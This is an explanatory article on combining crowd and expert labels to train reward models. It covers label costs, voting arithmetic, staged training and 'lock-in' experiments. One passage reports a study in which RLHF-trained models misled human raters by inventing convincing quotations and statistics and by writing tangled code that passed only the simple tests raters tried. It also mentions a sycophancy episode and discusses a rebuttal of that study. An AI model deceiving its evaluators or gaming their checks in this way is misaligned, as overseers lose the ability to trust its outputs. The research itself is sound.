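# Combining cheap crowd labels and scarce expert judgments when training reward models

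## Reward models, two kinds of labels, and the ways to combine them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers of language models need this score because nobody can write a formula that measures whether an answer is helpful or a legal memo is sound. They collect human judgments on a sample of outputs, train a reward model to predict those judgments, and then use it to score the millions of outputs that people don't have time to read.

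The score has two main uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes several responses to one prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In both uses, the reward model's mistakes affect the final product, so if the reward model overrates long answers, the assistant's answers will be too long.

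An early large example came from Anthropic. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowd workers hold open-ended conversations with a language model. At each step the workers saw two responses and chose the more helpful one, or the more harmful one when they were probing for bad behavior. The researchers trained a reward model on those choices and used its scores as rewards. They mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so the reward model learned the crowd's interpretation of those words.

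Crowd workers may judge everyday chat well enough but not answers about drug interactions or contract law, and the experts who can judge those answers are few and expensive. A developer who can afford many cheap labels but few expert ones has to decide how to combine them. The order of training could matter, since a thousand expert labels may affect a reward model differently when they come first than when they follow a hundred thousand cheap ones.

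### From preference pairs to scores

The usual training example is a preference pair: a prompt, two responses, and a label saying which response is better. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, sets out the standard way to turn such pairs into scores, the Bradley-Terry model. It converts the scores r(A) and r(B) of two responses into the probability that a judge prefers A:

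P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Only the difference between the scores counts. Adding 100 to both leaves the probability unchanged. Training then minimizes, on average over all pairs, the loss

L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Labels that contradict the reward model's prediction change the model more than labels that agree with it. Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 2. Since σ(3 − 2) is about 0.73, the model predicts that a judge will choose A 73% of the time. If the label favors A, the loss is 0.31. If it favors B, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient with respect to the score difference is about 2.7 times as large.

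When labels on similar pairs conflict, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability for each response equals the share of labels favoring it. If 70% of labels favor A, the best score difference is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 in A's favor.

The formula has no term for who gave the label, so unless the developer adds one, a crowd worker's label counts as much as a cardiologist's. Lambert notes that developers also usually make only one pass over the data, because repeated passes lead to overfitting. Each label is therefore used to adjust the scores only once, at whatever point in the run it comes up.

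### Who supplies the labels, and at what price

Crowd workers take small paid tasks through online platforms or data vendors, usually without any qualification in the subject. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a crowd-labeled preference pair costs about $1.30, based on the worker pay and sample count of a 2022 project. Simpler tasks cost less. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), having three crowd workers label the sentiment of an example cost £0.41 in total.

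The quoted price of crowd labels can understate their real cost, because researchers often discard crowd work. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had crowd workers judge whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. The labels cost $40.98 per 100 examples but $93.33 per 100 usable ones, because the researchers paid every worker and kept only the reliable workers' answers. Labels from local students cost $68.75 per 100, which made them cheaper per usable example.

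Ordinary users supply labels as a by-product of using a service and are not paid per label. Lambert describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, chat applications that occasionally show two responses and ask which is better, and the public website Arena, where visitors vote between models.

AI judges are language models that receive a prompt, two responses and instructions for choosing between them. Banerjee and colleagues paid $0.0102 per pair for help with general requests and $0.0194 per pair for summaries, including the cost of generating the text. For general requests, about 130 AI-labeled pairs cost as much as one human-labeled pair. The cost depends heavily on the judge, though. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* estimates $0.0025 per example for a model on one's own hardware and about $0.36 for a top commercial model, not far from what the crowd cost.

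Domain experts mostly charge by the hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, lists advertised rates of up to $400 for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Fortune (2026) found postings at Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI developers, from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. Mercor puts the average at $86.

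The cost of an expert label then depends on how long the expert spends on the pair. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 51 practicing lawyers to compare pieces of AI-written legal work, and the median comparison took 1.92 minutes. The researchers valued the lawyers' time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on how they had recruited them, or about $4 or $32 a pair. Many of the lawyers worked for free, so nobody paid those sums. The physicians in *ProMedical* (2026) spent about 30 minutes on each pair, checking both responses against detailed criteria, and received $4 for it, or $8 an hour. At the physicists' advertised rate, the same half hour would cost $85, about 65 times the crowd price.

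From here on, "cheap labels" means labels from crowd workers, users and AI judges, and "expert labels" means judgments by people qualified in the subject of the prompt. So a tax lawyer is an expert on a trust deed but a member of the crowd on a question about kidney disease.

### Random and systematic error

Price would matter less if cheap labels had only random errors, which differ from labeler to labeler and so average out. If each labeler independently picks the better response 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%. But labelers share systematic errors, so adding more labelers of the same kind doesn't remove them. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several causes of these errors in human judges, including limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots.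 It proposes pooling raters and weighting answers by the raters' confidence, which both work only if the raters aren't all confidently wrong together.

Banerjee and colleagues had an AI judge vote 32 times on every pair, and on average 91.9% of the votes on general requests matched the majority. As they point out, this consistency does not show that the judge reflects human preferences. For example, a judge with a fixed bias toward bullet points will also be consistent.

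Random slips and shared bias affect a reward model differently. Suppose response A is better in a certain type of pair. If random slips make 30% of the labels wrong, the trained model still scores A higher, but by a smaller margin. If a shared bias makes 70% of them wrong, the model scores B higher, and more labels from the same source make that wrong estimate more precise. The bias often follows a spurious feature, a property that predicts the cheap label without making the response better. Lambert lists length, formatting, flattery and the opening words of a response among the known cases.

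Expert labels also contain errors. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* agreed with the majority of their colleagues on which quality level was better only 66.2% of the time. Length may also explain about two thirds of their preference for the better work, although a thorough legal analysis often has to be long. Treating experts as the reference is a reasonable convention on specialist questions if several of them judge each important item.

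### Ways to combine the labels

In staged training, the developer trains the reward model on one set of labels and then continues on the other. Developers usually start with the cheap labels, which give the model a broad outline of a good response, and then use the expert labels to correct the details. If the expert labels come first, later training on the many cheap labels may overwrite what the model learned from them.

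Pooled training mixes crowd and expert labels in one run, so numerous crowd labels can outweigh the few expert ones. Suppose that on one type of pair, 70 of 100 crowd labels are wrong and all five expert labels are right. Only 35 of the 105 labels then favor the better response, and the reward model will rank that type of pair wrongly. Price differences easily produce such ratios. At $32 per expert pair and $1.30 per crowd pair, an even split of the budget buys about 25 crowd labels for every expert label.

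Banerjee and colleagues tested pooling human and AI-generated data on a budget of $13,000, spending 95% to 99% of it on human labels. In nearly every case, the mixture did worse on average than the better of the two sources alone. For summaries with Llama-3.1-8B, the mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons against a reference answer, compared with 72% for the best AI-data run and 59% for the best human-data run. The result bears on reward models only indirectly, because the researchers trained language models directly on the pairs, with no separate reward model, and did not choose their human labelers for expertise in the subject of each prompt.

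A developer can instead use the expert labels to weight or correct the cheap ones. In the example above, counting each expert label more than eight times would reverse the ranking. Data weighting goes further and gives every training example its own weight, for instance by lowering the weight of cheap labels that pull the model away from the experts' verdicts. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies data weighting to a reward model that had picked up surface cues from its training data. The method estimates how much each training pair affects the model's errors on a test of such cues, turns the estimates into one weight per pair, and retrains the model. The target there came from a public benchmark, but a set of expert labels could be used instead.

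Finally, the developer can train the reward model on crowd labels and use expert labels only for testing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) comes close to recommending this division. According to the guide, expert judgment is indispensable for safety-critical evaluation, and crowd work with strict quality control is often the only feasible source for a reward model's training set.

Real projects mix these designs. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) began with a small set of pairs that human annotators checked under a strict protocol. AI judges then labeled many more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. During these rounds, the reward model trained only on the AI labels. The researchers used the human-checked set to pick the best version of the model and find its weak spots, then gathered more pairs to address them. After eight rounds they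 had about a million pairs and continued the process without people. The annotators could consult search engines and AI assistants, but this is not equivalent to professional expertise.

### Two meanings of lock-in

For pooled training, counting labels roughly predicts the outcome. Staged training is harder to predict, because the result depends on how much the later labels change a model already trained on the earlier ones. In the running example, the crowd-label stage leaves the worse response ahead by 0.85. Each expert label reduces that lead, and enough of them would reverse the ranking. Whether five are enough, and whether the correction carries over to other pairs with the same flaw, depends on the model and the training settings.

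Lock-in is an effect of early training on cheap labels that remains after a given amount of later training on expert labels. It has a strong and a weak form, both measured against a fresh model trained only on the same expert labels.

- **Strong lock-in:** the staged model is less accurate overall than the fresh model. The developer would have done better to throw the cheap labels away.
- **Weak lock-in:** the staged model is at least as accurate overall, but it makes a particular error that the cheap labels taught more often than the fresh model does.

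Suppose, for illustration, that the fresh model agrees with experts on 70% of test pairs. A staged model that agrees on 65% would show strong lock-in. If a staged model agrees on 78% overall but on only 50% of the pairs where the longer response is worse, and the fresh model agrees on 65% of those pairs, then a preference for length has survived the expert stage, and the overall average hides it. Both definitions also refer to a stated number of expert labels, because an error that survives 500 labels may disappear after 5,000.

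### The experiment that would settle it

To test for both forms, researchers would start every run from the same pretrained language model, use the same cheap and expert labels, and vary only how they use the labels in training.

| Run | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Expert labels only, from a fresh start | The baseline for both forms of lock-in |
| Cheap labels only | Shows which errors the cheap labels teach |
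| Cheap, then expert | The case under test |
| Expert, then cheap | Shows whether the last labels simply win |
| Both pooled | Separates the effect of order from the effect of having cheap labels at all |

The pooled run matters because if it leaves the same error as staged training, the error came from the cheap labels themselves, not from their position in the sequence. The researchers would also have to tune the learning rate of the expert stage, since old errors could persist simply because the updates were too small to remove them. Repeating everything with several sizes of expert set would show how many expert labels it takes to remove a given error.

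Several experts would judge each test item. The test would need many pairs on which the crowd and experts disagree, because on pairs where they agree, a model that still makes the crowd's errors can look the same as one that no longer does. Sorting the disagreements by cause, such as length or confident tone, would reveal weak lock-in of the crowd's errors.

Such a test is expensive. With 500 disagreement pairs, the standard error of a measured accuracy is about two percentage points, so only fairly large differences between runs would stand out. Using 2,000 pairs would halve the error. At the values in *JudgmentBench*, having three lawyers judge each of those 2,000 pairs would cost between $24,000 and $192,000, not counting any expert labels for training. The expense is probably one reason so many researchers use substitutes, such as a small model's labels in place of a crowd's.

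## How crowd and expert judgments differ

The value of expert labels depends on how often they contradict the crowd's and on who is right when they do. Some researchers have crowd workers and experts label the same items and count the disagreements, but this doesn't show who is right. Others test raters on questions with known answers, such as whether a program works. This shows which raters are right, but most requests to an assistant have no known correct answer.

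### Where a few crowd workers match an expert

The best-known early comparison favored the crowd. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to redo five language tasks that experts had already labeled. In one, workers read 100 news headlines and scored how much anger, fear, joy and other emotions each expressed. The 7,000 crowd labels for this task cost $2. A single worker's scores had an average correlation of 0.42 with the experts', where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, while one expert's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the other experts'. When four workers' scores were averaged, their correlation with the experts' rose to 0.59.

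The other tasks gave similar results. When ten workers judged whether one sentence follows from another, their combined vote matched the reference answer 89.7% of the time, while experts had agreed with each other on 91% to 96% of such items. In another task, workers read 177 passages containing the word "president" and chose among three meanings of the word. The majority disagreed with the reference label on one passage, by nine votes to one, and a check showed that the reference label was wrong.

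Snow and colleagues also trained simple models to predict the emotion scores. On five of seven scales, a model trained on one crowd label per headline beat one trained on a single expert's labels, although both predicted poorly. Snow and colleagues suggest that one expert's biases affect all of that expert's labels, whereas the biases of several workers partly cancel out.

All five tasks required little more than fluent reading, so the experts had almost no relevant knowledge that the workers lacked. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019) found the opposite with models that extract information from medical abstracts. A model trained on crowd labels for 5,000 abstracts did worse overall than models trained on expert labels for a fifth as many. The crowd-trained model's extractions were more often correct, but it missed much more of what it should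 have found. Neither study trained a reward model, but together they suggest that the number of crowd labels needed to match one expert label depends on how much specialist knowledge the task requires.

### The arithmetic of voting

If three independent raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78% of the time. The majority is right when all three raters are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). With five such raters, the majority is right 84% of the time.

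Now suppose the 70% is an average over two types of item. On four fifths of the items, each rater is right 80% of the time. On the remaining fifth, something misleads most people, and each rater is right only 30% of the time. A single label is still right 70% of the time, but voting improves accuracy much less.

| Votes per item | Uniform crowd | Mixed crowd, all items | Mixed crowd, misleading items |
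|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% | 22% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% | 16% |
| 11 | 92% | 81% | 8% |

With more votes, the mixed crowd's accuracy stays at about 80%, because the crowd gets almost every misleading item wrong. Even when all five raters agree, the mixed crowd is wrong 11% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the uniform crowd. In *Small but Mighty* (2020), crowd workers and an expert checked rewritten sentences. The expert confirmed more than about 80% of the rewrites that three workers had all accepted, though the sample was small.

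Crowd workers can share a view that experts don't hold. SummEval is a dataset of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers scored each summary on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found almost no correlation between the two groups' average scores, at most 0.07 on any criterion. Yet each crowd worker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. Hiring more such workers would therefore give a more precise estimate of the crowd's shared view, but not of the experts' view. This crowd would also pass a standard check of whether raters agree with each other.

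Narayanan stresses that the comparison doesn't show which group is right, but one result hints in the experts' favor. Sixteen different systems wrote the summaries, and which system wrote a summary explains 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores but only about 1% in the crowd's, no more than chance would produce. If some systems wrote better summaries than others, the crowd missed it. However, the experts had the advantage of seeing one another's scores before a second round of scoring, while the crowd had only one round, so part of the gap may come from procedure rather than expertise.

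One remedy is to give reliable workers' votes more weight. Snow and colleagues did this by measuring each worker's accuracy on a few expert-labeled items. In the simplest version, a worker who is right with probability p gets a weight of log(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.2 for a worker who is right 90% of the time and 0 for one who guesses. Their fuller version raised accuracy by 4.0 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 on a task about the order of events. Unweighted voting can even lower accuracy. In *REALM* (2026), a model trained on majority votes on toxic comments reached 66.6%, compared with 70.8% for one trained on the raw labels, because unreliable workers dominated the votes.

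*RE-PO* (2025) estimates each rater's reliability from the preference data, without expert labels. This helps against careless raters, but when most raters share an error, such a method will tend to rate the few who got it right as less reliable. Weighting raters by their accuracy on expert-labeled items avoids that problem, though a single weight per rater still can't correct for someone who is generally accurate but fooled by confident prose.

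### MultiPref: the same pairs before both groups

MultiPref, a public dataset of preference pairs, offers the closest thing to a direct comparison of crowd and expert judgments on reward-model data. It contains 10,461 pairs built from 5,323 distinct prompts, according to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025). Two crowd workers and two experts (people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject) judged every pair. The 227 raters said which response they preferred overall, whether the preference was clear or slight, and which response was more helpful, more truthful and less harmful. About 26% of the overall judgments were ties.

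In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared expert and crowd judgments. The two experts on a pair gave different answers 50.1% of the time, counting a tie as a separate answer. To avoid having to resolve these disagreements, Jha looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The experts' answer differed from the crowd's on 23.6% of these pairs, and the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them.

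Chance alone could produce a figure like Jha's 9.2%, because two small panels from the same population would also contradict each other sometimes. If four interchangeable raters each independently pick the better response 80% of the time and are split into two pairs, the pairs name opposite winners in 11% of the cases where both are unanimous. Regrouping MultiPref's raters into mixed pairs, each with one expert and one crowd worker, would give a baseline. If mixed pairs contradicted each other as often as the expert and crowd pairs do, expertise would explain little of the disagreement.

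Other results in the same study suggest that the groups do differ somewhat. Six language models wrote the responses in MultiPref, and switching from expert to crowd labels changed their win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points. The six models kept the same ranking, but Jha calculates that the same shifts would change the order of ten models 86% of the time. Jha expects the switch to affect reward models more than rankings, since reward models learn from individual pairs, but did not test this.

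No published experiment appears to have trained one reward model on MultiPref's expert labels and another on its crowd labels. Researchers who used the dataset mostly mixed the groups. Kaufmann and colleagues drew one of the four labels at random for each training pair, and the *RE-PO* experiments weighted raters by estimated reliability, not by qualification. When Kaufmann and colleagues gave the reward model the level of agreement among the four raters on each pair, its score on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose by 3.0 points, and it needed about 30% fewer pairs to match standard training.

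AI judges agree more with the crowd on some datasets and more with experts on others. All three judges that Jha tested on MultiPref agreed more with the crowd, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. On SummEval, Narayanan's largest judge had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) also found that AI judges agreed with SummEval's experts more than the crowd did, on every criterion except fluency. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared crowd workers and language models with the human coders of 14 earlier papers. Agreement with those coders averaged 0.33 for the models and 0.20 for the crowd, on a scale where 0 is chance, although the crowd did better in three of the papers.

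The difference may arise because SummEval and the 14 papers asked raters to apply stated criteria, while overall preferences in MultiPref can depend more on personal taste. Whatever the reason, a developer can't assume that AI labels will repeat the crowd's errors or that they will avoid them.

### What wins over non-experts

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, looked for features of responses that cause crowd workers to misjudge them. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with a hidden instruction to use a particular style, such as cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers then checked the responses for errors and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the responses themselves to provide the expert reference.

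| Style of the response | Crowd reported a factual error | Researchers reported a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As responses became more assertive, the researchers found more factual errors in them and the crowd workers found fewer. Even if every error the workers reported was real, they caught at most about 57% of the errors in cautious text, 21% in text written without a style instruction and 9% in assertive text. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because when the researchers planted responses to a different prompt in an earlier part of the study, workers rated these lower more than 97% of the time.

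The researchers' judgments are an imperfect reference because the researchers were not specialists in every topic and checked only about 60 responses per style. The increase from 20.3% to 24.6% is therefore only about two responses, but the gap between the crowd and the researchers is far too large to explain that way.

Workers in a separate group gave each response an overall quality score, which is closer to what a reward model learns from. These scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the response sounded. This could be because better responses sound more confident, rather than because raters were misled by confidence. Factual errors lowered the overall scores, but much less than refusals to answer did. A reward model trained on such labels could learn to treat a confident tone as a sign of quality and a false statement as a minor flaw. Ordinary users can also reward flattery, as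 the 2025 ChatGPT sycophancy episode showed.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared raters' judgments with known answers. In a reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could see the passage, the answer an AI model had chosen, and the model's argument for it. In a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether an AI-written program was correct, and they could run it. Raters judged outputs from a model before and after RLHF, using 250 questions for each task.

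For the reading task, the researchers trained with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of answers in the same task, and the other on votes from Arena. For programming, they replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
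|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of the same task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

RLHF barely improved the models' correctness, but raters approved their outputs more often. In the reading task, the trained model invented convincing quotations and statistics. In programming, it wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests raters tried. The raters put in at least as much effort as before.

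How much of this would occur under ordinary RLHF is disputed. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* re-examined the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never saw the passages. The model being trained could therefore learn only to sound right. With full passages, a newer model and some other fixes, training on the Arena-based reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The re-examination covered only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with human raters.

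The flaws weaken the claim that normal training teaches models to mislead, but the measurements of the raters still hold because real people judged real outputs. Even before the model had any RLHF, raters were wrong about 41% to 43% of the time on a two-way choice in the reading task. Many of the freelancers described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, and the programmers knew the language, so this was not an unskilled crowd. Since the reference answers came from people without time limits and from extensive program tests, the study mainly shows what hurried checking misses. An expert who spends two minutes on a pair may make some of the same mistakes as a crowd worker.

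### How often experts disagree

Expert judgments are an imperfect reference because experts disagree with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes a benchmark in which physicians judge whether an AI model's answer to a health question meets a stated criterion, such as referring an emergency to a doctor. The benchmark contains 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, usually two per case. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time overall, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree on about 35%.

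Most of the variation in physicians' verdicts is specific to the case. Differences between physicians account for only 2.4% of it, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians don't explain the disagreement. Physicians agreed on clearly good answers and split on borderline ones, although this is partly a matter of arithmetic, since a case on which everyone agrees can't count as borderline.

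Borgohain and Mariathas also found that missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, whereas real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Supplying the patient's age or history may therefore make expert labels somewhat more consistent. The gain would be limited, because missing context and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

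Clearer instructions also help experts agree. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle both images and text, used subject experts paid $250 an hour. The share of items on which all the experts agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75% after the instructions were improved.

Narrow questions may also be easier to agree on than overall quality. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained raters scored how much AI responses to people in distress soothed the person or helped them see the situation differently. Their agreement was 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for reframing, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the small sample left wide margins of error. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, who compared legal work as a whole, agreed with the majority view of their colleagues only about two thirds of the time.

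In the expert stage of staged training, if each expert label is right 80% of the time and the experts' errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. A developer who buys one label per pair instead of three can label three times as many pairs on the same budget, but with about twice the error rate.

### When the lay judgment is the right target

Some disagreements involve no error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that raters favored different responses in about 39% of MultiPref's pairs, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Three of the researchers read samples of these pairs and categorized the causes of disagreement, allowing more than one cause per pair.

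| Cause of disagreement in MultiPref | Share of sampled pairs |
|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% |
| Formatting | 20% |
| Unclear request | 20% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% |
| Factual or other errors in a response | 14% |
| Technical level | 10% |

The rest mostly concerned safety and refusals. By this count, only about one dispute in seven (14%) was over an error that an expert could settle. But if all four raters overlooked a false claim, they might well have agreed, and the pair would never have entered the sample. The researchers may also have mistaken some specialist errors for differences of style. So the 14% is weak evidence of how often experts could correct a crowd, especially on the technical prompts where a developer would most want them.

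Reward models can hide disagreements over taste. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on majority labels and on all the individual labels, and both kinds favored one response about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed. Adding expert labels may only make such a model favor the experts' taste instead of the crowd's. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that experts' own disagreements on subjective tasks are partly real differences of judgment, which averaging would erase.

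One prompt in MultiPref comes from someone who has overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" and wants an explanation. A physicist can tell whether an answer gets the quantum mechanics right. But a lay reader can better judge whether it makes sense to someone new to the idea, and a physicist who prefers the more technical answer may judge this poorly. It is therefore sensible to have physicists decide which answers are correct and lay readers choose among those. Researchers could try this with MultiPref because it has separate judgments of truthfulness and helpfulness. They would use the experts' labels for truthfulness and the crowd's for helpfulness.

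## Experiments that train reward models in stages

A reward model trained on crowd labels first starts the expert stage having already learned the crowd's mistakes as well as its correct judgments. Several teams have trained reward models in two stages and compared them with models that skipped the first stage. For the first stage they mostly used votes from public websites, which are free and number in the millions, and for the second they used smaller datasets, usually collected with more care.

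### Web votes before human comparisons

Training reward models in stages goes back to Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021). The paper added a stage called preference model pretraining between a language model's ordinary pretraining on text and its final training as a reward model. This stage used cheap comparison pairs from three websites to get more out of the expensive human comparisons in the final stage.

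| Source | Training pairs | Which text counted as better |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites | 5.8 million | The answer with more votes, with a bonus if the asker had accepted it |
| Reddit | 1.1 million | The comment with more votes |
| Wikipedia | 1.4 million | The passage after an editor had undone suspected vandalism |

The researchers then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on seven smaller datasets, one at a time. In one, trained workers had chosen the better of two summaries. In another, HellaSwag, the task is to pick the most sensible continuation of a described event. The other five came from a collection on ethics, with questions such as whether an action is morally acceptable or which of two situations is more pleasant. The researchers compared results with and without the extra stage for models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52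 billion parameters.

With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the extra stage clearly raised average accuracy in models above about 1 billion parameters but did not help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the larger models gained less. This makes sense if models learn much the same things from web votes as from the first few thousand human comparisons. A developer with only a few hundred expert labels would then gain the most from cheap ones.

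The websites had little in common with the final tasks, but making the training data more similar to a task still helped. In one variation, the researchers replaced the worse Reddit comment in each pair with text from a language model. This transferred better to HellaSwag and somewhat better to the summaries, both of which contain machine-written text. Results were mixed on the ethics datasets, which people wrote.

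### Why good and bad tags beat rankings

Askell and colleagues also changed the form of the first-stage labels, and the result is directly relevant to lock-in. Votes produce rankings in which answer A is better than answer B. The researchers turned each ranked pair into two new pairs, each comparing one answer with itself under two different tags. The model had to score "GOOD: A" above "BAD: A" for the better answer, and "BAD: B" above "GOOD: B" for the worse one.

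Pretraining on tags transferred better than pretraining on the original rankings. Averaged over the final datasets, accuracy was 5 percentage points higher after fine-tuning on 500 pairs and 2 points higher after fine-tuning on 5,000, although the results varied a good deal between datasets.

This surprised some of the researchers, since the final task is itself a kind of ranking. Their explanation is that if the final labels order responses differently from the web votes, fine-tuning first has to "unscramble" the order the model has already learned.

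The loss functions show why tags leave more freedom. Training on rankings minimizes −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), which pushes A above B. After millions of such pairs, the model has placed every kind of text on a single scale. Training on tags minimizes two other terms:

−log σ(r(GOOD: A) − r(BAD: A)) and −log σ(r(BAD: B) − r(GOOD: B)).

Neither term compares A with B, so adding 10 to both of A's scores changes neither term. The first stage therefore doesn't determine how A's scores compare with B's, and the later labels can be used to learn this.

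The advantage of tags shrinks as the number of later labels grows, so the effect of the old ranking seems to fade, at least on average. But at the $32 a pair from *JudgmentBench*, 5,000 expert pairs would cost $160,000. The 5- and 2-point differences also don't measure lock-in as defined earlier, because they compare two kinds of pretraining with each other, not with a fresh model.

To test their explanation, Askell and colleagues built an artificial dataset with no language in it. They ranked all 676 two-letter combinations, from AA to ZZ, in random order. Each "text" was one combination repeated several times. They then made four scrambled copies of the ranking by swapping randomly chosen combinations 10, 40, 160 or 640 times. By a rough calculation, these swaps reverse the order of about 2%, 7%, 23% and 45% of all pairs. For a fifth dataset, they only labeled the top half of the ranking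 as good and the bottom half as bad. They pretrained one model on each of these five datasets, then fine-tuned all of them on the original ranking.

The more scrambled the first ranking was, the more fine-tuning examples the model needed. Past a certain amount of scrambling, it did worse than a model with no pretraining. The tags worked about as well as a moderately scrambled ranking. Even 640 swaps leave slightly more than half of the pairs in the right order, so a first ranking can do harm when it is nearly unrelated to the right one, not only when it is the reverse.

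Crowd and expert labels probably differ less than that. On the MultiPref pairs where each panel was unanimous, the two panels chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time, close to the rate for the 40-swap copy. The comparison is loose, though. The model can't infer the rank of PQ from the rank of AC, so it has to relearn each misplaced symbol separately, whereas errors about real responses often share a cause, such as length. A few expert labels might correct many of these errors at once, or none if the expert pairs rarely separate length from quality.

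### A first stage that did lasting harm

In the standard recipe, Askell and colleagues added a second objective to the pretraining stage. The model had to predict the better text word by word, as in ordinary language-model training, as well as score it higher. An appendix compares the combined objective with the preference loss alone.

Without the word prediction, pretraining helped only when there were few fine-tuning examples. With more examples, the pretrained model did worse than one that had never been trained on the web votes. The published curves are for Reddit pretraining followed by fine-tuning on summaries or HellaSwag, and the researchers report similar results on their other datasets. This meets the definition of strong lock-in, except that the later labels did not come from experts.

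The researchers suspect that training on the preference loss alone led the model to learn "trivial" features, such as the length of a text or how often certain words occur. They did not check whether the fine-tuned models still relied on these features. Word prediction alone worked about as well as no extra stage, so the benefit of the standard recipe came from combining the two objectives.

The harm may also depend on the settings of the second stage. The fine-tuning runs used one fixed learning rate, a tenth of the pretraining rate, and made a single pass over the summaries and HellaSwag. Larger updates might have removed the old features. The remedy only added an objective to the first stage, which suggests that lock-in depends on how a developer trains on cheap labels as well as on what the labels contain.

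### WorldPM and 15 million votes

Askell and colleagues had few good human datasets to fine-tune on. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, returned to the method with larger datasets and newer tests. The team, from Alibaba's Qwen group and Fudan University, first compared websites by training a model on 800,000 pairs from each. Their results show that the choice among free labels can matter a great deal. On RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, the model trained on Stack Exchange votes scored 84.4, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. A model trained only on votes from the mathematics section of Stack Exchange scored 83.3.

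The team then trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. For the second stage they used three public datasets: HelpSteer2, with about 7,000 pairs from paid annotators; UltraFeedback, with about 100,000 pairs that GPT-4 had judged; and RLHFlow, a collection of about 800,000 pairs. They also fine-tuned models on each dataset without first training them on the Stack Exchange pairs.

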